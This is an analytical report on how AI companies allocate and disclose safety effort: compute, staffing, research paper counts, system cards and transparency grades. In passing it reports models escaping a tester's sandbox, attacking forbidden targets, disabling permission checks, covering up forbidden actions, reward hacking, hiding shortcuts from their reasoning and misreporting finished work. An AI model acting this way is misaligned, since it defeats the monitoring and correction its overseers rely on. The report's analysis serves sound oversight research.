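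Monitoring is a running cost rather than an investment in research. If OpenAI doubled the amount of training it monitored, the cost would roughly double without anyone learning anything new about alignment. The cost presumably fell during the two weeks when OpenAI paused some of its training, although the pause was itself a safety measure. OpenAI's 20% can't be directly compared with Anthropic's 6% to judge which company is more generous, because the first is a surcharge on certain work and the second is a share of all research computing.

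The delays may well have cost OpenAI more than the monitoring did. The company wrote that the stricter security "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. A safety budget wouldn't normally include the cost of delays, because it comes mostly from training that didn't happen and products that arrived later. Delays could still be one of the best signs of what a company is willing to give up for safety.

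By that measure, OpenAI did more than Anthropic in August 2026, even though Anthropic's leaders usually sound more worried. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue. Axios, quoted by The Next Web, called this a "script flip". But the companies were in different positions, and the break-in and Astra's test results explain OpenAI's spending better than any difference in their leaders' stated fears.

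### What companies say about their safety staff

Staff numbers would be a useful second measure because they include work that needs little computing power. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their technical safety research teams, describe their work, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, but most of the companies that replied left out the number.

| Company | Teams it named | Technical staff |
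|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects, including Preparedness, interpretability and alignment evaluations | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | Not given |
| Z.ai (a Chinese developer) | Safety Center | 10+ |

Google DeepMind answered other survey questions, but the published answers show no reply from it to this one. Mistral and xAI didn't return the survey. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but such evidence is harder to find when a company doesn't answer questions.

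OpenAI's list fits a company concerned about severe risks. Six of the eight entries are mainly about loss of control, such as work on oversight and on models that scheme against their developers. The other two, Preparedness and dangerous-capability evaluations, are largely about weapons and cyberattacks. None is about everyday harm. But the survey asked about technical safety research and gave examples such as AI control and interpretability, so companies had little reason to mention staff who protect teenagers or investigate fraud. Z.ai's only team works on immediate product safety, including filters and attempts to trick its models. Without staff numbers, a list doesn't distinguish a team of three from a team of 100.

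Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of safety effort because AI does more of the work. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Monitoring needs even fewer people, so a company could greatly expand it without hiring anyone. One of Anthropic's systems flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for a closer look, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer.

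Job advertisements are another possible source. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of postings from Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on November 25. A researcher could sort the job descriptions into categories such as alignment, weapons testing and user protection, then check whether hiring changed after a new law or an accident. This would measure the hiring the two companies planned rather than their actual staffing, because one posting can lead to several hires or none, and postings don't capture staff who move between teams. Job titles can also mislead, since a "safeguards engineer" might work on risks ranging from nerve agents to spam.

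Departures are easier to notice than hires because people who leave often announce it. The Next Web cites an Axios report that several senior alignment staff and the head of ethics had left OpenAI. These losses may have badly hurt OpenAI's safety work, but they don't show that the company was shrinking it, because nobody has published how many people it hired in the same period.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

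OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattacks. The company called this streamlining ahead of its planned sale of shares. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

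On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

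In both accounts, different senior people now look after different risks, but the accounts differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI named Preparedness as a subteam in its survey answers, but the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the reported change.

The areas OpenAI assigned to its research leaders are the three tracked categories in its framework, which is decent evidence that a company's written list of risks affects how it organises its staff. This structure may also have a weakness, because a model that is good at both hacking and hiding its intentions is more dangerous than either ability suggests alone, and hiding falls outside those three categories. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks together. Jain could combine the teams' findings, but as head of safety she presumably has plenty of other work.

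OpenAI also spread the Superalignment team's work across other groups in 2024, which makes the Financial Times' account easier to believe. The Preparedness work has better protection because OpenAI's framework requires tests in each tracked category, whatever the team is called. But the framework doesn't set a minimum number of staff to run the tests, and neither account covers whether the number of testers changed.

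## What company safety research is published on

AI companies don't publish their safety budgets, but outsiders can count the research papers they publish on each topic. If a company's leaders say they fear losing control of AI, one would expect it to publish more papers on that than on, say, fraud. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these counts about what companies choose to write about in public, but little about what they spend.

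### An early count of 80 papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and if the research could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. Each paper was put in the one category that fitted best.

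| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations, including dangerous-capability tests | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous abilities from a model | 2 | 3% |
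| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The table has no separate row for everyday harm because Delaney and colleagues looked only for research on large-scale risks. The table therefore can't show whether the companies neglected everyday harm.

The researchers also asked whether each topic would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback improves usefulness the most, since it makes a chatbot much better at working out what a user wants. Research on power-seeking could make products less useful. A customer who wants an AI agent to run a supply chain needs it to plan ahead and pursue a goal persistently, the tendencies that worry safety researchers. There were 31 papers on human feedback and three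 on power-seeking, as one would expect if commercial incentives mattered a lot.

Interpretability fits this explanation less well, because most customers never notice it and any commercial benefit is indirect. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 or 19 interpretability papers (Delaney and colleagues give both totals). Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than incentives that apply to every company. Anthropic's large share is probably the best evidence in any of the counts that a company's convictions affect what it studies, though the mix of researchers it already employed could also explain it.

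### How a language model sorted 1,178 papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider definition of safety research, which included bias, privacy, policy and the effects of products in everyday use. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. These organizations published 9,439 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability (383 from companies and 795 from universities).

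The researchers started with OpenAlex, an open database of research, and searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly by reusing Delaney and colleagues' collection. They didn't add research from Meta's website, so they probably undercounted its output.

A keyword filter then kept only papers that mentioned a word like "safety", "bias", "risk" or "testing", which removed about half of them. Many papers use such words in passing, so one of OpenAI's smaller language models screened the remaining papers by title and abstract and rejected most of them. It sorted the rest into eight categories and wrote a justification for each choice.

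The researchers' definition of "post-deployment risks", the category for products in use, covers papers on chatbots that flatter their users. But the model could give each paper only one label, and it put several papers on flattery and persuasion under alignment and other headings. Companies may therefore study the effects of their products somewhat more than the category totals suggest.

Strauss and colleagues split the credit for joint work by each institution's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This reduces the companies' 383 safety papers to 255 and the universities' 795 to 438. The method stops a company from getting full credit for one author out of 30, but it gives the person who led the work no more credit than someone who only gave advice.

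On this measure, safety made up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers and about an eighth of the universities'. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly of models before release. The researchers describe a "notable acceleration" in alignment and testing from 2020–2022 to 2023–2025, though their bar charts don't label each topic's share. Policy and the effects of products in use remained low priorities throughout, and safety research on AI agents was largely absent.

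The charts count papers, so a topic's share could have fallen even if its number of papers grew. The growth is probably real, since it occurred even though the second period was nine months shorter than the first. Strauss and colleagues write in their introduction that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers", but their detailed findings support only the weaker claim that it is much more prominent at universities.

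### The small gap between companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4% of company papers, compared with 6% of university papers, covered high-stakes uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of products in use.

These subjects account for 67 of 1,527 company papers and 217 of 3,578 university papers. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 such papers, or 26 more than they did. Across five companies and just over five years, that is about one more paper per company per year. Universities, which don't have AI products to protect in the way these companies do, wrote about these subjects nearly as rarely.

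The researchers got the 4% by searching all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, for keywords, so it isn't a share of safety research either. The table gives their counts, with percentages calculated from them. A few papers appear in more than one row.

| Subject of the keywords | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
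| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| False answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Without medicine and misinformation, the companies would be level with the universities or slightly ahead. Universities often have hospitals, which may explain part of the difference in medicine. The companies published at twice the universities' rate on false answers and coding errors, presumably because customers complain about a chatbot that makes things up. Commercial incentives can evidently lead a company to study an everyday harm as well as to neglect one.

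The keywords are fairly crude. The medical search used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper about patients that contained none of these terms. No keyword covered suicide or self-harm. "Financial" would match irrelevant papers, such as one about building a better tool for bankers, and only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety. Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, is closer to loss of control than to everyday harm. With errors like these, a gap of less than two percentage points is weak evidence that companies neglect everyday harms more than universities do.

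Strauss and colleagues blame companies' choice of research topics on commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats unlikely but catastrophic futures as the main concern. Both would push a company towards alignment research, so the number of alignment papers can't show which mattered more. The narrower topics used by Delaney and colleagues are more useful for this. If fear of catastrophe were the main cause, one would expect many papers on power-seeking, honesty, misaligned test models and control. Those four topics had seven papers between them, compared with 31 on human feedback.

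Neither cause explains the universities' record very well. A simpler explanation, which Strauss and colleagues also discuss, is that academics can't see how people use the products, because companies hold the chat logs and incident reports and rarely share them. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers secure access to such data, and the case for this doesn't depend on the gap between 4% and 6%.

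### Anthropic's apparent decline

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke tried a quicker method, using a Gemini model to judge from each title whether a post or paper was about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which went back only to 2023, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

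Safety's share of published research was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three, showed a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that this reputation mostly dates from around 2023 and that somebody judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. Finke also offered a more innocent explanation, that safety research had kept its share of Anthropic's work while the company's product teams had started to publish more.

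Readers raised three objections:

- Finke's count left out a second Anthropic site, which carries a lot of safety research that never appears on the company's main research page.
- Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with chatbots. This lowers its safety share even if the teams behind Gemini do plenty of safety work.
- Companies keep most of their research on making frontier models more capable to themselves, so nobody outside knows the total that safety should be a share of.

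The first objection could undo the surprising result, because the share on the main page would fall if Anthropic's safety researchers increasingly posted on the second site, even if they were producing more than ever. The second site, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, was active in 2026, with posts from May to July on blind spots in AI monitors, ways to limit sabotage by scheming models, and case studies of models that sabotaged code or helped with fraud. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on controlling untrusted models two years earlier, so at least one gap in their table has begun to close.

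The third objection is harder to address because it applies to every count of this kind. Suppose a company produces 20 safety results and 80 capabilities results a year. If it publishes all the safety results and 20 of the capabilities results, safety makes up half of its publications. If the next year it still publishes all the safety results but only five of the capabilities results, safety's share rises to 80%, though the research hasn't changed. Growing secrecy about capabilities could explain part of the rise in OpenAI's share.

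Anthropic's own totals are more reassuring about the company, though they don't show a trend. At the start of December 2026, its *Research* page listed 50 posts from the alignment team, 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models, and 35 from interpretability. Together these make up 53% of the 232 posts listed under its seven teams, if no post counts twice. Societal Impacts, which studies how AI affects people and is probably the team closest to everyday harm, had 30. Economics had 28, engineering 30 and science 20. Those last three teams produced only about a third of the posts, which counts against the argument that Anthropic has become an ordinary technology company.

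### Safety papers at the big conferences

The largest of the newer counts, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers the whole field of machine learning. A language model classified all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, although one had not yet held its 2026 meeting. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3% over that period. These figures exclude most everyday harms because fairness and factual reliability had separate categories.

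Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 657 of the 2,328 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Delaney and colleagues found the same two topics leading at the three companies, but in the reverse order. Most of the growth came from researchers with no tie to the safety organizations and funders that the count tracked. Those organizations and funders were connected to five of the nine safety papers in 2019 and to 150 of 954 in 2026. A topic's popularity at Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore partly reflect what researchers across the field find interesting.

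A company's total in this count also depends heavily on the rule for assigning credit. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 safety papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic, but it led only 42 of the 107. Strauss and colleagues' fractional method would give a third figure, because that method depends on how many co-authors each paper had. Someone comparing companies across two studies could easily think priorities had changed when the studies had only assigned credit differently.

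### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its old goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old approach as breaking a model down into parts that people can understand, then working out how the parts produce its behavior. The team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

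One reason was that reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss more of what the model is doing. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

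Anthropic's interpretability team also put a lot of work into investigating accidents in which the company's models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The company needed to know why the models had done this, which often involved finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

This shift can be traced because the team has stated its old goal, its new goal and its reasons for the switch. Lindsey writes that the priorities had shifted over the past year, so the announcement mostly describes something that had already happened. The team changed how soon it wanted its work to be useful, but loss of control remained Anthropic's main concern.

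Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced much the same change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. The break-ins of summer 2026 can't explain that decision because they happened after it. Both companies' teams most likely changed direction because of what researchers had learned about the method, perhaps together with faster progress in AI. Anthropic's accidents may have pushed its team further in a direction the field was already taking.

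None of the paper counts would show this shift, because a paper that maps every component of a small model and a paper on a monitor for a commercial model would both be counted as interpretability.

### Why paper counts are a poor measure of spending

Papers differ enormously in how much computing they need, and safety research often needs relatively little. Safety accounts for about a sixth of companies' papers in Strauss and colleagues' data and roughly half of the posts on Anthropic's research page, but it used only 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different companies and periods. But estimating safety's share of computing from publications could easily give a figure several times too high.

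Companies' choices about what to publish also distort the comparison. Safety papers can improve a company's reputation and help it hire, while papers on training better models help competitors. But Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because a detailed account of a model's defenses could help people bypass them.

Paper counts also understate work on everyday harms because much of that work isn't research. A company can hire 200 moderators or improve its parental controls without producing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although filters are a routine part of running a chatbot. A low count for everyday harm could mean that a company neglects it or that the company assigns it to operations staff.

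Comparing research topics within one company is safer than comparing companies, provided the company publishes different kinds of safety research equally freely. Anthropic's 12 interpretability papers are decent evidence that it cared more about interpretability than about, say, removing dangerous knowledge from models, but they would be much weaker evidence that it spent more on safety than Google DeepMind did.

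Published research and stated priorities differ most on biological weapons. Safety frameworks commonly track them, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists only three papers on biological risk among its 2,328, and another 55 on dangerous-capability tests of all kinds. Companies report many of their weapons tests in system cards, which don't go through conferences and which Strauss and colleagues left out of their count. Companies also have an obvious reason not to publish the details.

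## What companies disclose about each risk, and what they leave out

Three long system cards came out within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is for the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users. The companies wrote the documents under the same laws and after the same summer of break-ins, so they are fairly easy to compare.

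### How many pages each risk gets

Loss of control takes up the most space in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards. OpenAI's has about 51 pages on whether Astra obeys restrictions, deceives people or could evade monitoring, and about nine in total on harmful requests, users under 18, health and false answers. Anthropic's has 49 pages on alignment, 18 on harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias, 16 on biological and chemical weapons, and 14 on cyberattacks.

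You wouldn't expect this from OpenAI's framework, because it puts most of loss of control in research categories, which have no thresholds. The Hugging Face break-in probably explains some of the pages. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model attempts extremely hard hacking problems while there is an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, where the model isn't supposed to look. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra did so in none.

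Anthropic also devotes 27 pages to model welfare, meaning whether the model has interests that might matter morally. That is 1.5 times as many as it devotes to harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias combined. No law described so far requires this disclosure, and presumably few customers ask for it, so it is decent evidence that a company's convictions affect what it discloses.

Page counts are a crude measure, though. A page of results on suicidal users could take clinicians months to produce, while a single automated run might produce ten pages of graphs. The chapters also overlap. When a coding agent falsely claims to have finished a job, OpenAI files that under alignment, but to the customer it is mostly an ordinary product failure.

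### Thresholds, outside testers and release decisions

The table shows what OpenAI reports for each risk in the Astra card.

| Risk | Main tests | Yardstick | Outside testers named | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Eight tests of laboratory and design skills | Experts' scores or a preset pass mark | SecureBio | Rating determines safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Benchmarks, and supervised attacks on real software | Written "Critical" definition | Irregular | Rating determines safeguards |
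| AI self-improvement | Five tests of AI research tasks | "High" threshold | None | Rating determines safeguards |
| Loss of control | Tests of obedience, deception and evading monitors | Mostly the previous model | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Some tests can block use inside OpenAI |
| Harm to teenagers and distressed users | Difficult conversations, many based on real ones | The previous model | None | A "safety bar" with no number attached |
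| False answers | Conversations that users had flagged | The previous model | None | None stated |

The standard for judging a result matters more than the number of tests. In one biology test, Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. A group of 36 virologists had averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its pass mark at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra passed three of the four tests for the "High" level and none of the four for "Critical", so OpenAI kept the "High" safeguards in place. With these details, readers can follow the reasoning from the score to the decision and disagree at any step.

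The everyday-harm results are harder to use. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, but it could still be unsafe for them. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models had handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the results can't show how many teenagers get harmful answers.

Disclosures about loss of control come closer to giving a real frequency. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many serious flags for Astra as for its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or started helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it monitored.

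However, the pass marks for the weapons tests are less certain than they look. OpenAI calls them "indicative" and says some were difficult to set. For three of the "Critical" biology tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises a similar problem with Anthropic's card for its next model. He agrees that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, but wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without that information, readers can see every score and still not know how the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

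Anthropic's result on manipulation shows how much discretion this leaves. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they presumably applied before the model scored in that range too. A test is a weak safeguard if any worrying score can be classed as inconclusive.

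Anthropic covers some everyday harms more fully than OpenAI does. It includes separate sections on political bias, a standard discrimination benchmark and election integrity, while OpenAI's chapters on model safety, health and false answers have no equivalent. Anthropic also discloses that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It released the model anyway, noting that safety instructions on its own website improved the results.

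The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's report is organized like those in the other reports. Its 11 pages cover how an attack might happen, whether the model reached Google's thresholds, what independent testers did, and whether the model recognized the tests or deliberately did badly on them.

Companies report more fully on tracked categories than on everyday harms, in the sense that they set fixed thresholds and state how the results affect release. The law is at least part of the reason, since SB 53 and the EU's Code both concentrate on severe risks. Reporting on loss of control falls in between, because companies run many tests and use many outside testers, but few of the results would stop a release.

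The cards also change quickly. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added a section called MentalHealthBench to its usual health tests. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moved the tracked categories from their place as the tenth chapter of the Astra card to near the front.

### What outside testers can add

Outside review is most convincing when it changes the product. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading screening when OpenAI's external filters were turned off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of filters had refused throughout, so the public was probably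 never exposed, but the model had lost one of its layers of protection, and SecureBio reported the problem. SecureBio also published its own account of the episode, which is better evidence than a company's summary of its testers' views.

Outside testers sometimes reach a different view from the company's. Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, up from 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, watched Astra break into the official version of a widely used browser. OpenAI reported both results and chose the more alarming rating.

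Testing for loss of control was more rushed. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is awkward for OpenAI, which relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning to catch bad behavior. But the institute couldn't finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

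Disclosing more numbers doesn't always help readers. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Readers therefore can't tell how much to discount the model's other alignment scores.

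### How the transparency indexes grade companies

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven reviewers read the evidence, decided how much weight to give each indicator, and graded the companies in six areas. These are the grades for the top three.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
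| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

All three companies get their lowest grades on the danger that their leaders talk about most gravely. This doesn't necessarily mean they neglect it, because the grades measure different things. "Current harms" includes standard safety benchmarks and watermarks for AI-made content, which a company can handle well with known methods. The "Existential safety" grade depends on whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI far more capable than today's. Nobody has such a plan, so a company could put most of its safety staff on the problem and still get a D.

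The institute also campaigns on extreme risk, and this affects the index. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore publish excellent data about harm to its users and still lose marks for not endorsing the statement. For that reason, I wouldn't read much into the gap between a B+ and a B-.

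The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate academic project, focuses more narrowly on disclosure. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about building and releasing their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also changed some of the indicators and added companies. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. That last gap matters most for everyday harms, because they mostly happen in individual conversations after release.

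Weapons safeguards have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because companies change their models so quickly. But companies can learn something useful about the risk of a future pandemic by testing a model before release, whereas discrimination and worsened distress are already happening and could be counted.

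### When a top priority brings secrecy

Anthropic's reporting on AI that speeds up AI research suggests that companies are not always most open about the risks that worry them most. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was accelerating the company's research in line with current trends, and that METR's testing of the model was consistent with Anthropic's assessment that the risk was low.

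METR then got access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The two months between the card and METR's estimate may explain some of the difference, but I suspect access explains more, because testing what a model can do doesn't show an outsider how much it has sped up the company's work.

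Readers can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could accelerate other developers. This reason follows from its stated priority, because if fast AI progress is dangerous, so is publishing ways to speed it up. But that information would also be valuable to competitors, so Anthropic would want to keep it secret even if it had no safety concerns.

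Secrecy about the evidence matters more when the conclusion is disputed. Mowshowitz cites METR's figure as about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three, and he strongly objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered its threshold for accelerating AI research. Yet in an amended share filing dated November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models". Perhaps Anthropic was assessing the present model in the card and the trend in the filing. An investor who read only one of these documents would have got a rather different picture from one who read both.

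OpenAI at least stated its conclusion plainly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company's November card rated the model "High" for self-improvement, a level the September model had not reached.

### Google's account of a training error

Some disclosures hurt a company enough to be evidence of its sincerity. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Dragan and Popa described a mistake that Google had made while training a model.

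Developers penalize models for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a good score in training. Google accidentally applied this penalty to the reasoning that one model wrote out before acting. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In effect, the training taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would think the penalty had worked.

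Google chose to illustrate the point with its own mistake. The account gives critics an easy quotation and lets competitors learn about a problem that Google discovered through that mistake. But it also helps Google defend its policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. In the same post, Google reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

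Google's admission concerns loss of control, as do several other awkward disclosures. OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the year's incidents, and reported that Mythos 5.1 had broken out of an outside tester's sandbox to read files. Perhaps researchers in this field are more used to being open, and it is also easier to admit to a danger when nobody has been hurt yet.

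### Four reasons for silence

Sometimes a company doesn't publish a result because it has none. OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user were contacting each other, and it helpfully says in the Astra card that none of its measurements capture this. More often, readers find nothing and can't tell whether a test went badly or was never run. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked for xAI's tests of AI research ability and found none.

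Legal exposure is another reason. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame partly on chatbots. If a company published an estimate of how often its model answers suicidal users badly, the families' lawyers would use it. This gives companies a motive to report scores on artificially hard conversations and leave out rates for ordinary ones. OpenAI has a good technical reason for using hard cases, since its models had nearly reached the maximum score on the older tests, but outsiders can't tell whether legal concerns also influenced the choice. Legal concerns can also make a system card longer. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that many things have to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong", and skips most of them.

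Companies withhold information that would help a competitor. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. This secrecy probably hides more about everyday harms than about catastrophic ones, even though it sounds neutral between risks. Outsiders can test whether a model can help make a pathogen, but they need the training data to find out whose private messages it was trained on.

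Finally, companies withhold some information because it can be dangerous in itself. OpenAI tests its biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shows them only to selected outsiders. It also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because people were still running vulnerable versions. Those names no longer need to be secret once the software is fixed, but the scenarios may have to stay secret indefinitely.

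This last excuse doesn't apply to most everyday harms. A company that published how often its model discriminates, or how often it upsets a vulnerable user, would embarrass itself but would hardly help anyone cause harm. If it withholds those results, one of the other three causes is more likely to be the reason. For weapons risks, a company could cite a real hazard to withhold an embarrassing result, and the public would have to rely on whichever outsiders the company had allowed to see it.

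## Chatbot users in distress and biological weapons compared

OpenAI works on both its users' mental distress and the danger of biological weapons, and has published enough about each to compare how it handles them. Both can lead to deaths. Distress already affects a great many people, mostly one at a time, while a biological attack aided by a chatbot is a possible future event that could kill thousands at once. OpenAI's safety framework tracks biological weapons but not distress.

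### How many users show signs of distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even the tiny shares OpenAI reported represent many people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
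| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

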